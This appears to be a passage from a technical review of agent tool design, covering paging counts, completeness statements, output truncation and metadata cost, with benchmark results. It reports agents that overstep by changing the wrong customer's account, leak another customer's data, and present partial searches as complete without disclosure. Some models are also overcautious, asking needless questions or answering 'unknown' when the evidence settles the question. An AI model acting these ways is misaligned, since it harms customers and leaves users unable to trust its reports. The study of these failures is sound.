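| One of two, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

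Listing both records lowered the earlier agents' rate of acting by 60 percentage points compared with a single match. Giving the count lowered it by only 25 points, although the count is equally strong evidence that two records match. Most agents had understood the count. In a separate test, Qwen3 Coder Next answered "two" 99% of the time when asked how many reservations matched, yet it carried out the action in 95% of runs with the same search result.

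Agents could open the second record with one more search call. Earlier agents that opened it before acting went ahead in 72 of 855 runs (8.4%), compared with 1,496 of 2,025 (73.9%) for those that did not. Since the agents chose whether to look, some of this gap may exist because cautious agents are more likely both to look and to hold back. A comparison within one model is more informative. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, it opened the second record in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and its rate of acting on an ambiguous name fell from 95% to 3%. When there was only one match, it still acted in 96% of runs.

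When the count was above one, the three newest models always opened the counted record and then never acted. They acted in every run where the count was one, so their response was close to perfectly selective. With the note "Other reservations may also match", they mostly stopped even when only one reservation existed, acting in 4% to 13% of those runs. The note reads the same whether or not other reservations exist, so models cannot use it to decide when to stop. As a result, customers with a single reservation are asked a needless question.

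These models' behavior differs sharply from that in the logs Petrova and colleagues collected, but the settings also differ. These models needed only one extra call to complete a list of two, and their next step was irreversible. A coding agent with a long list of files may have another way to find what it needs.

The test also returned only one record per page. Most real tools return ten or more, so two people called Sophia Silva would normally appear on the same page. The test always supplied the total and the has_more flag together, so it does not show whether the flag, which is easier to compute, would work alone.

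The earlier agents did better when they were also told to ask before acting if the description fitted more than one record or if a record contradicted the user. With the count, this instruction cut their rate of acting from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents became so hesitant that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single match. Only seven agents reliably acted when there was one record and held back when there were two.

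### Why caution cannot replace a missing sign

When nothing signalled the second record, the newest models went ahead as if there were only one. As with the four kettle histories, the tool results contained nothing for them to react to. Zhao and colleagues prove that without such a signal, an agent can't adjust its behaviour to the second record, however many lookups it makes. Suppose there is one matching reservation in one world and two in another, but the agent has the same instructions in both, and every lookup available to it returns the same results with the same probabilities. The agent is then equally likely in both worlds to act before asking the user a question.

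The proof also covers worlds where the probabilities of the possible transcripts differ slightly. If no set of transcripts is more than five percentage points more likely in one world than in the other, the agent's probability of acting differs by at most five points between them.

The same reasoning applies to a warning in the prompt, a second model that reviews the call, or a check in code. If the safeguard relies on the same lookups, it must lower the rate of acting by the same amount in both worlds. The experiment supports this: with no sign of a second record, the added instruction made 23 of the 36 earlier agents more than 20 points less likely to act on a single match, but no agent's rates for one and two matches differed by more than nine points. To hold back only when a second record exists, an agent has to ask the user or have a lookup whose results differ between the two worlds.

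Tools often discard signs that more records exist. Zhao and colleagues surveyed the code of 418 lookup tools. Among tools for the Model Context Protocol and agent toolkits that cap their results, 85 of 211 (40%) gave no count, flag, cursor or notice. In 73 of those 85, the underlying service did report that more records existed, but the wrapper dropped it. One wrapper for the payment company Stripe leaves out the has_more flag that Stripe returns. The researchers picked the tools by hand and had models label most of them, so the 40% is not an estimate for all tools. Many of the tools would be easy to fix, since the wrapper only has to pass on a field it already receives.

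### When the count contradicts the user

Sometimes a count works at least as well as a list. In a second set of 16 tasks, the user makes a claim about the record, as in "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The search result either gives the number of items in the folder or lists them. When the claim is false, the folder contains exactly one item. The table shows how often agents went ahead, averaged over the earlier agents that acted in at least 80% of the unproblematic runs (18 agents for reservations and 27 for folders).

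| Task | No problem | Problem counted | Problem listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second matching reservation | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| The same, and the user adds "There is only one" | 98% | 78% | 33% |
| Item in a folder the user calls empty | 95% | 28% | 29% |
| Item in a folder, and the user makes no claim | 83% | 67% | 69% |

For folders, a count stopped agents as often as a list did. Zhao and colleagues had expected the gap found with reservations to reappear, but the tests they had fixed in advance did not find it. They interpret this to mean that the earlier agents check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust a claim about any other record unless they can see that record. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. For example, deleting the folder is certainly wrong on the user's own terms, whereas the first Sophia Silva may be the right one.

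When the user called the folder empty, agents had a claim to test, and they were far less likely to delete a folder with something in it. But when the user said "There is only one", it reassured them. With that sentence, the share of runs in which GLM-4.7 opened the second reservation fell from 79% to 5%, and the share in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%. The newest models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

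A count beside the record can be enough when the risk comes from the record itself, such as unpaid invoices on an account the user wants to close. If the risk comes from a competing record, the tool should return both records.

### Two customers with the same name

Returning both records has a drawback when they hold private data. Zhao and colleagues examined this in tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated shoppers and changes their orders. One of its tools finds a customer by name and postal code and returns the first match. No two customers in the original data share both, so this weakness never affects the original tasks. In 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the shopper's name and postal code, then ran 13 earlier agents.

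They compared the original lookup with three others. One returned every match, and another did the same but hid part of each street address. The last, a street check, returned no account until the agent supplied a matching street. In the runs below, the simulated shopper knew the street and would give it if asked. A leak means the agent showed the shopper a value found only in the other customer's records, such as an email address or order number. The table separately counts cases where the agent named the other customer's street.

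| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Leak | Other street named | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one such customer exists | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match, which is the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, averaged over both orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
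| Street check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.5% |

Newer models still changed wrong accounts with the original lookup, which gave no count of matching records. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each ran 40 tasks with a shopper who had no extra instruction about the street, and they changed the wrong account in 11 and 7 tasks, respectively. Both models open the second record whenever a count reveals one. When the lookup returned every match, neither model changed a wrong account, but they completed only 2 and 9 of the 40 tasks, mostly because they asked for an email address that the shopper did not have.

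Hiding part of the address mostly moved the leak into the agent's question, because agents read out both street names so that the shopper could choose. The street check avoids this because the agent never receives the candidate records. Its error message gives only the number of matches and the missing detail: "2 users match this name and zip code; street_address is required". In the terms of the proof, the check adds a lookup whose result depends on which customer is asking.

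The zeros in the last row follow from the design if the shopper knows the street and answers truthfully. In the experiment, the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The check both named the detail to ask for and withheld the accounts, and the researchers did not test these changes separately. They also did not test a shopper who has forgotten the street or lies about it. Anyone who knows a customer's address would pass the check, so a real shop still needs proper authentication.

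### Telling the user what is missing

An agent may be shown that its search was partial and still present its answer as complete. In one part of the reservation experiment, Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 earlier agents, so it would have been acceptable to go ahead and then mention the second match. Twelve of the agents acted after seeing the count, and 11 of those 12 mentioned another match in at most half of the runs where they did so.

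*MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) examines disclosure in much larger searches. Its benchmark asks an agent to find every document that meets a condition, such as every medical paper reporting a certain drug reaction, in collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. About one document in 20 qualifies. Each agent completed 100 runs on random halves of the collections, and the researchers read its final messages.

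| Agent | Qualifying documents found | Admits the result may be incomplete | Mentions only a limitation of method | Mentions neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 62.8% | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 69.6% | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 81.9% | 72 | 27 | 1 |

The two Codex agents missed the most documents and were the least likely to warn of gaps, giving no sign in 184 of 200 runs that anything might be missing. They usually read a sample of documents, wrote matching rules and used a program to apply them to the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly divided the documents among helper models, which found more of them but cost about nine times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so the difference in how often the agents warned of gaps may come from the model or the harness.

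The agents searched local files through a shell, and no tool returned a has_more flag, so this was not a test of paging fields. The instructions asked for a list of documents in a file and did not ask the agents to report how much they had covered. Even so, a user who asked for every qualifying document would want to know that the agent had read only a few of them.

A general warning would not show the user how much is missing. Claude Opus 5.5 gave an admission or a caveat in 99 of 100 runs, including nearly all those on two medical collections where it found about 97% of the answers. One of the rare Codex admissions was far more useful because it gave counts: "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed".

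A harness could report coverage without relying on the model. Zhang and colleagues computed it from the logs by checking which documents' distinctive phrases had appeared in any tool output. In one GPT-6.1 Sol run over all 290,956 documents in the largest collection, 287,809 never appeared in the tool outputs. The harness could attach that number to the answer, along with the number of documents that only a program had checked.

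## Saying whether a source is complete

An agent can read every page of a result and still miss something, because the source itself may have gaps. Suppose the customer asks whether the kettle has been recalled for a safety fault. The agent searches a register of recall notices for the model number and gets an exact total of zero. It can answer "no" only if the register contains every notice for such products, rather than just those that shops happened to forward. The tool therefore has to report whether the register is complete.

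### Reading a missing record as "false" or "unknown"

Databases have long followed one of two rules for missing records. The closed-world assumption treats whatever a source does not state as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) shows the difference with an example of four teachers and three students. In its records, teacher a teaches students A and B, teacher b teaches B, teacher c teaches C, and teacher d does not appear.

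| Question | Closed-world answer | Open-world answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a teach B? | Yes | Yes |
| Does c teach B? | No | Unknown |
| Who does not teach B? | c and d | No one can be named for certain |

The records are the same in both columns, and only the rule for reading them differs.

The closed-world rule saves space, because false facts usually far outnumber true ones. Even this small school would need eight negative entries beside its four positive ones. An airline lists only the flights it runs, and a reader takes a missing entry to mean that no such flight exists. But Reiter warned that using the rule means assuming total knowledge of the subject. The rule can also produce a contradiction. If a database records only that the kettles are "in Glasgow or Perth", neither location follows from the records, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts the record that one is true.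 Reiter proved that no such contradiction can arise in a consistent database built from plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion.

Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, consider both the closed-world and open-world rules too extreme. Their example is a knowledge base that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenships. Under the closed-world rule, it correctly answers "no" when asked whether she was an Australian citizen, but also answers "no" for France, which is wrong. Under the open-world rule, a source that stores only positive facts can never support a "no".

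The local closed-world assumption treats only named parts of a source as complete, so a fact missing from those parts is taken to be false, and a fact missing elsewhere is unknown. Some systems guess which parts are complete, for instance by assuming that a source with at least one value for an attribute has all its values. Razniewski and colleagues report that this guess often holds, though it would fail for Curie's citizenships. A tool designer who knows how the source gets its records can often state which parts are complete without guessing.

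### Completeness statements

A completeness statement specifies which part of a source is complete. Let K be the records a source holds, K* the records an ideal source would hold, and σ a selection such as "awards won by Marie Curie". The source is complete for σ if

σ(K) = σ(K*).

When this is true, a record missing from σ(K) is also missing from σ(K*), and the agent can answer "no". The definition works only if K* is clearly defined. As Razniewski and colleagues point out, no one could certify a complete list of Albert Einstein's hobbies, because it is unclear whether eating chocolate counts. A list of United Nations members has no such problem. Similarly, a register can be complete for "recall notices issued by the regulator" but hardly for "safety problems".

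The idea of returning statements about completeness with query results goes back to 1986. Motro's *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* describes a database of music recordings that is complete only for domestic record companies. A search for Beethoven symphonies on the CBS label would return a complete answer, while a search for recordings conducted by Toscanini would return an answer marked complete for domestic recordings only. Motro considered these statements particularly useful when a complete answer was empty, since the system could then tell the user with authority that no such recording exists.

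Completeness can also vary within one answer. *Identifying the Extent of Completeness of Query Answers over Partially Complete Databases* (Razniewski, Korn and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a log of warnings from network equipment. Extra rows in the log mark Monday and Wednesday of the current week as complete, but some of Tuesday's reports have not arrived. A user asks for this week's warnings about equipment that a hardware team is repairing. The database returns one warning for each of the three days and marks the answer complete for Monday and Wednesday. The user can't tell whether Tuesday's warning was the only one that day. Repair records from one team, D, are also incomplete, but this doesn't affect the answer's completeness because a complete list of teams shows that D doesn't work on hardware.

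Several completeness statements can together cover a question that none covers alone. In an example from *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (2016), one statement covers the crew of a mission, and two others cover Tony's children and Ted's children. The records show that the crew is Tony and Ted, so the source is complete for the crew's children.

Questions that contain a "not" need more care, because a gap in the source can add wrong rows to the answer. *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements* (Darari, Razniewski and Nutt, 2014) gives the example of a source that is complete for Oscar winners but not for people with tattoos. A query for Oscar winners without tattoos could then return tattooed winners whose tattoos are missing from the source.

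| Query | Is every returned name certain? | Could names be missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar winners | Yes | No |
| Oscar winners with tattoos | Yes | Yes |
| People with tattoos who have not won an Oscar | Yes | Yes |
| Oscar winners without tattoos | No | No |

The last query returns every winner whose tattoos the source failed to record. An agent would make the same mistake if it listed "kettles in stock that nobody has recalled" from an incomplete recall register. Darari and colleagues prove that every row of such an answer is certain if, for the items that meet the positive part of the query, the source is complete for the negated part. In the kettle example, the register has to contain every recall of a kettle in stock, but it may omit recalls of toasters. If the stock list is also complete, the answer includes every kettle that qualifies.

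### When a model may answer "no"

A source can be complete and still not cover the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, express the condition in terms of scope. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence contains no support for a "yes", a "no" is justified only when the evidence is complete for S(E) and

S(q) ⊆ S(E).

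An agent might be asked whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from a complete index of the whole conference, that supports answering "no". It isn't enough for the phrase to be missing from a complete index of the main track or from the top 20 search results, even if all three sources show the same titles.

Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, around this condition. Its synthetic part has 2,500 pairs of prompts on subjects such as student records, grant rules and medical contraindications. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and the same facts, and they differ only in how they describe the coverage of the evidence, as a test of selective response requires. None of the facts supports a "yes". The right answer is "no" for one prompt, where the evidence is complete for the question, and "unknown" for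 the other, where the evidence is either partial or complete only for a scope that does not contain the question's.

The researchers tested three fairly small models with several prompts. Each cell gives the rate of unjustified "no" answers, then the rate of needless "unknown" answers.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
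| States the rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" as the default when unsure | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, with a second call to check the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |
| Model first writes out both scopes | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |

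Without the rule, all three models said "no" too readily. Gemma gave few needless "unknown" answers, but only because it seldom said "unknown" at all. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 23–48% to 68–80%. Other instructions mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. For example, a second check cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers to 8.8% but made it answer "unknown" on 42.3% of the questions that the evidence settled.

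Partial evidence misled the models more often than evidence with the wrong scope. With no rule in the prompt, Haiku answered "no" to both members of 67.9% of pairs with partial evidence and 13.3% of pairs with a scope mismatch. The other two models also did this more often with partial evidence, as did all three models under every other prompt.

Wording made the largest difference. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both answers right in 95% to 100% of the pairs that stated completeness openly, as in "this is the complete list" or a close paraphrase. Other pairs only implied it through the type of source, attributing the same titles to either "the master index" or "the highlights digest". The models got both answers right in just 6% to 15% of these pairs, mostly because they treated the digest as complete. A person might also hesitate over some of these names, since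 a "master index" can have gaps. This gives tool designers a reason to state completeness in its own field instead of relying on the tool's name to imply it.

Models also made errors when the text mentioned a complete source but did not establish that the evidence shown came from it or covered the question. In a further set of pairs like this, with the same prompt, Qwen got both answers right in 33% of pairs, Haiku in 76% and Gemma in 62%. A tool that returns a few search hits should therefore avoid describing them as "from the complete national register", because "complete" describes only the register.

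When a model wrote out the question's scope, the evidence's coverage and a verdict, the earliest mistake was in the coverage field in 45% to 72% of wrong outputs. A tool could supply that field.

Real documents gave similar results. The models used the rule and step-by-step reasoning to answer from some of the titles in two sets of conference proceedings, with no plain statement that others were missing. Qwen gave an unjustified "no" in 34% of cases, Haiku in 72% and Gemma in 97%. For drug labels, the models received an official summary, which includes a notice that it doesn't contain all the information needed to use the drug. The rates fell to 3%, 15% and 0%, respectively. The two kinds of document differ in other ways, so the notice may not account for the whole gap.

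### When the rule is explicit

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) states in its prompts which rule applies and which predicates, or types of fact, are complete, so models don't have to infer coverage. In one scenario, a service may deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The service has passed its tests, but the records contain nothing about approval. The claim that it may deploy is unknown under the open-world rule and false under the closed-world rule. Under the local rule, the claim is false if the list of complete predicates includes permission to deploy, and unknown otherwise.

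The benchmark has 320 scenarios, each under all three rules, for 960 questions. In 128 scenarios the records settle the answer, so the rule makes no difference. The other 192 test whether a model follows the rule, and a scenario counts as correct only if all three answers are right. In a second version, the model had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. The last column shows how often the model asked for more information when it should have denied the request because the rule made the answer "false".

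| Model | All questions | Scenarios where the rule matters | False under the local rule | Needless requests for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 21.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 23.4% |
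| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that interprets every missing fact the same way scores 70% without getting any rule-dependent scenario right. Llama 4 Scout's overall score was little better than that. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and the answer key is sound.

The middle three models were too cautious. They were right every time the local rule made the answer "unknown", but they also answered "unknown" in 38% to 50% of the cases where it made the answer "false". A working agent this cautious would ask questions that the tool result had already answered. The models in CROWN-QA, by contrast, tended to answer "no". This could be because the benchmarks used different models, or because CROWN-QA described its evidence in ordinary language while ClosureBench used formal rules.

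Two extensions resemble an agent using several tools or making several calls. In one, the model received a complete source and a partial source and had to choose which one to rely on. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a gap in the partial source as proof of absence in 29.7% of the relevant cases. Mistral Medium made the opposite mistake, failing to draw a conclusion from the complete source in 28.6%. In the other, the list of complete predicates changed during a conversation. When the list shrank but still covered the question, the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout changed it to "unknown" in 97.3% of these cases, Mistral Medium in 33.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4.0%.

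Neither benchmark ran real tools or included the strongest models of late 2026. Both put the coverage information in the prompt, and the experiments with search tools that report a miss showed that some agents give less weight to a tool result than to a prompt. The evidence supports stating coverage explicitly rather than implying it, but it doesn't show how often an agent would act on a completeness field inside a tool result.

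### Fields for a completeness statement

To apply the scope condition, an agent needs to know what the tool searched, which period the records cover, what they leave out, and whether they are exhaustive within those limits. For the recall register, the result could look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "no_match",
  "query": {"model": "KT-40"},
  "coverage": {
    "scope": "UK recall notices for kitchen appliances",
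    "period": "2019-01-01 to 2026-11-30",
    "excludes": ["products sold only on online marketplaces"],
    "exhaustive": true
  }
}
```

Suppose it is early December 2026 and the KT-40 has been on sale in ordinary shops since 2016. The same empty result supports different answers to different questions.

| Customer's question | Supported answer | Limit that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a UK recall in 2025? | No | None |
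| Has there ever been a UK recall? | None from 2019 to November 2026, and unknown outside those dates | Period |
| Was there a recall in France? | Unknown | Country |
| Have customers reported overheating? | Unknown | The register holds recalls, not complaints |

The word "exhaustive" applies only within the stated limits, so the tool should always return those limits with it, never a bare "complete: true". If the field is missing, the agent should treat the source as open. The tool should repeat the completeness statement with every result, since the models in ClosureBench often lost track of which part was complete when that part changed. If an agent combines results from several sources, each source needs its own statement.

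A source may hold every record but not every detail in each record. The recall register could list all notices while recording injuries for only some of them. In that case, an empty injuries field doesn't mean that nobody was hurt. The tool can list which fields are complete, much as ClosureBench lists complete predicates.

Code can do part of the comparison. If the scope consists of dates, country codes and product categories, a harness can check whether the query falls within each. But the query may be narrower than the customer's question. If the customer asks about Europe and the agent searches only the UK, the query would pass the check, and only the model could detect the mismatch. The models in CROWN-QA were moderately good at this. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both answers right in 75% to 87% of the pairs that tested a mismatch in scope.

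### False claims of completeness

A false claim that a source is complete can do more harm than no claim. If a list of product recalls is wrongly marked complete and doesn't mention a customer's kettle, the agent tells the customer that nobody has recalled it and has no reason to look further. A careful agent would otherwise answer "unknown" or search elsewhere. The better an agent follows the completeness field, the more reliably it repeats the mistake. Wrongly marking a source as incomplete does less harm, since it usually leads to an extra search or a needless question.

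Neither CROWN-QA nor ClosureBench includes false completeness claims, so they can't show whether a model would notice evidence contradicting such a claim, such as a recall notice elsewhere in the conversation that is missing from an "exhaustive" register.

A completeness claim that was true when written can become false as the world changes. Darari and colleagues suggest adding timestamps to completeness statements for this reason, and the end date in the register's coverage serves the same purpose. Errors can also arise between the source and the agent. The account may lack permission to see some records, or a wrapper may return one page while copying "exhaustive: true" from the documentation of the full source. Any program that filters or shortens the records after the source sets the flag must narrow the stated scope to match or change the flag to false.

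Computing the flag from evidence is safer than writing it by hand. In the network example, the database would add the row for Wednesday only once all of Wednesday's reports had loaded. Razniewski, Korn and colleagues note that some data streams work similarly, sending a marker once all records up to a certain time have arrived. The recall register could extend its end date each night only if every feed from the regulator had loaded without error. If a feed failed, the date would stay the same, and the result would still support a "no" for the earlier period.

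An independent count can expose a false claim. If the regulator's annual report gives 140 recalls and the register holds 131 for that year, the register is incomplete. When no such count exists, designers can estimate the size of the full set by a method related to the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond. Razniewski and colleagues describe a version for sources that many people contribute to. If the source holds D items, and f₁ of the n items in a sample of contributions appear only once, the estimated full number is

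D / (1 − f₁/n).

If a register has 900 notices and 20 of a sample of 200 appear only once, the estimated total is 900 / 0.9 = 1,000, which suggests that about 100 are missing. Such estimates converged on the true number for five of eight classes in tests on Wikidata, a large public knowledge base. They are accurate enough to prompt a check of the register, but not to justify setting "exhaustive" to true.

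## Shortening long outputs and the token cost of metadata

Even when a source returns every record, the agent may receive only some of them, because the harness often shortens a long result before passing it to the model. Shortening can remove metadata along with the data. Each added metadata field also uses tokens.

### Four ways to cut a result

Suppose the harness allows 85 characters per result, and the stock tool returns these 114:

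```json
{"shelves": [{"id": "G1", "units": 5}, {"id": "G2", "units": 4}, {"id": "G3", "units": 3}], "no_reply": ["Perth"]}
```

The simplest rule keeps the first 85 characters:

```text
{"shelves": [{"id": "G1", "units": 5}, {"id": "G2", "units": 4}, {"id": "G3", "units"
```

The cut has removed the "no_reply" field, the only sign that Perth's kettles are missing. It has also broken the JSON, so a program that tries to parse the result will stop with an error. The model can still read the fragment and may guess from its abrupt end that more text followed, but it can't tell that the lost text was a warning. Tools usually write their fields in a fixed order, so this rule tends to delete the same fields every time.

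A rule that takes account of the format can drop whole rows instead:

```json
{"shelves": [{"id": "G1", "units": 5}], "shelves_omitted": 2, "no_reply": ["Perth"]}
```

This version has 84 characters. It shows fewer shelves, but it is valid JSON, keeps the warning and gives the number of shelves left out.

| Rule | What the model sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the start | The first fields | Later fields vanish, and the format usually breaks |
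| Remove the middle | Both ends | Records in the middle vanish, and the format usually breaks |
| Drop whole rows | Every field, with fewer rows in long lists | The dropped rows may include the one the agent needs |
| Save to a file | A pointer, perhaps with an outline or preview | The agent may never open the file |

The first rule keeps metadata only if it comes before the payload. Tool designers rarely know which harness will handle their results, so the safest place for a status, count or warning is at the start.

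### Lost fields in a fault-finding agent

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, measured this loss in their own agent, which diagnoses computer faults from detailed Linux logs. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%) at a fixed length, and every cut result became invalid JSON. The largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the model's context window, so there was plenty of room for the missing text.

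Before they were shortened, the results contained two lists of containers, which are programs packaged to run in isolation. The first list, near the start, reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, and the second, near the end, in 4.7%. Faults that started a new process appeared in the first list, and the agent found 40 to 55 of every 60. Faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the second list, and the agent found 0 to 24 of every 60. This pattern alone can't show that shortening the results caused the failures, because faults in running containers may be harder to find.

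The researchers therefore repaired the harness and then put the positional cut back, keeping the agent, tools and tasks the same. In one version of the experiment, they also reversed the order of the fields so that the cut removed the list naming the faulty process. The table gives the median per run for faults that started a new process.

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Tool calls | Results cut | Computations | Input tokens |
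|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, whole rows | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 567,000 |
| Positional cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 5% more |
| Positional cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 14% more |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 12% fewer |

The cut didn't reduce accuracy, but it made the agent do more work. With the fields reversed, the agent needed 43% more tool calls and twice as many computations to reach the same answers. Sehgal and colleagues had predicted that accuracy would fall in that version, but it didn't. The faulty process was the busiest in the log, so it appeared in the first rows of every sorted table the agent made, and the cut kept those rows.

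They conclude that a cut causes wrong answers only when the agent has no other route to the evidence. A replay of a larger system fits this explanation. The faulty container was one of several similar ones, and its activity did not set it apart. The result that listed it was 33,370 characters long, and the limit was 6,000. The cut kept 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late one. The agent named the right service in three of six runs with intact results and in none of five with cut results. With so few runs, chance could account for the difference.

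Sehgal and colleagues also read the code of seven agent frameworks. Two cut tool output by position. langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents removes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three don't cut tool output, which postpones the problem until the context window fills up. One shortens only its own tracing data. The seventh has a shell component that cuts by whole lines and adds a notice that it has done so. Limits elsewhere are often higher. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a default limit of 25,000 tokens per result.

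### Saving the full output to a file

Saving a long result to a file preserves all of it, but the agent then has to choose to read it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, tested this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents ran simulations to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. In one condition the harness pasted the program's report into the conversation, and in another it supplied a table of contents and left the report in a file.

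GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the filed report in 42% to 60% of runs. They answered instead from a second file they had told the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751, while the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The options included 2.750 and 2.751, and GPT-5.1 truncated the longer value and chose 2.750. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs and almost never made this mistake.

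To rule out differences in the simulations, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued from that point under both conditions. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with it in a file, a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

They then added two notices to the tool description and to every result, one explaining how to round and the other stating that the report was the authoritative source and that the agent should not answer from its own files.

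| Delivery | GPT-5.2 skipped report | GPT-5.2 accuracy | GPT-5.1 skipped report | GPT-5.1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 0.0% | 67.7% | 0.0% | 65.8% |
| In a file, no notice | 57.0% | 63.3% | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| In a file, how to round | 55.1% | 59.5% | 45.9% | 56.6% |
| In a file, which file to trust | 0.0% | 66.8% | 1.6% | 61.7% |
| In a file only if over 100,000 characters | 5.3% | 67.9% | 1.1% | 61.8% |

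The notice about which file to trust nearly ended the skipping, while the rounding advice changed little. Putting the report in a file had not lowered GPT-5.4's overall accuracy, yet the same notice raised its score from 73.4% to 81.6%. The test was unusually sensitive to this fault because the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. Still, any harness that saves output to a file should tell the agent which file holds the official result. If the output fits comfortably in the context window, the harness can avoid the problem by showing it directly.

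### What a truncation notice should contain

*TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analyzed 600 published coding-agent runs from two harnesses and two open-weight models. Of 56,164 tool results, 518 (0.92%) carried a notice that the harness had shortened them. Of these notices, 468 included advice, such as narrowing the query with a search command, and the other 50 only marked the cut.

Agents narrowed the query in 76.9% of their next actions after a notice with advice, compared with 44.0% after a bare marker. No agent repeated the same command unchanged, and only one of the 468 notices with advice was followed by the end of the run.

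The comparison is observational, so the two kinds of notice may have followed different commands or come from different harnesses. The sample also included only 50 bare markers, and it is unclear from the logs whether the agents recovered the text that was cut. A better test would cut the same output at the same point and change only the notice. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's advice to use truncation messages to steer agents towards small, targeted searches.

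A useful notice gives the amount shown, the amount left out, the order of the rows and a way to get the rest. For the kettles it could read, "Showing 40 of 52 shelves, in shelf order. To see the rest, ask for shelves 41 to 52." Like paging fields, the counts let the agent work out what it can safely claim, and the second sentence gives it the next call. If the agent needs only a total, the notice should point to a query that adds up the shelves inside the database.

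Like a completeness flag, the notice has to match what the model receives. If the tool returns 40 of 52 shelves and the harness then drops 25, the harness has to change "showing 40 of 52" to "showing 15 of 52".

### What a metadata block costs in money

Suppose each result carries a 60-token block of metadata with a status, a count, a time and a source. Over 100 calls the blocks add 6,000 tokens to the conversation, but the number of tokens billed is much higher because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. The model processes the first block 100 times and the last one once, for a total of 60 × (100 × 101 / 2) = 303,000 tokens.

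Most of these are cheap. Model providers store the processed form of text they have already seen and charge less to reuse it, often about a tenth of the normal price. This is called prefix caching, and it works as long as the earlier part of the conversation stays exactly the same. If m is the number of tokens per block, n the number of calls and c the cached price as a share of the normal price, the blocks cost as much as

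m × (n + c × n(n − 1) / 2)

tokens at the normal price. With m = 60, n = 100 and c = 0.1, that is 35,700 tokens. At $1 per million input tokens, the price Kumar and Pandey use for their comparisons, the blocks cost 3.6 cents with caching and 30 cents without it.

The median turn in that corpus costs about half a cent at that price, so a run of 100 turns costs about 50 cents and the metadata adds about 7%. Saving seven turns would offset that cost. For comparison, the positional cut in the fault-finding agent added 15 calls to a median of 53.

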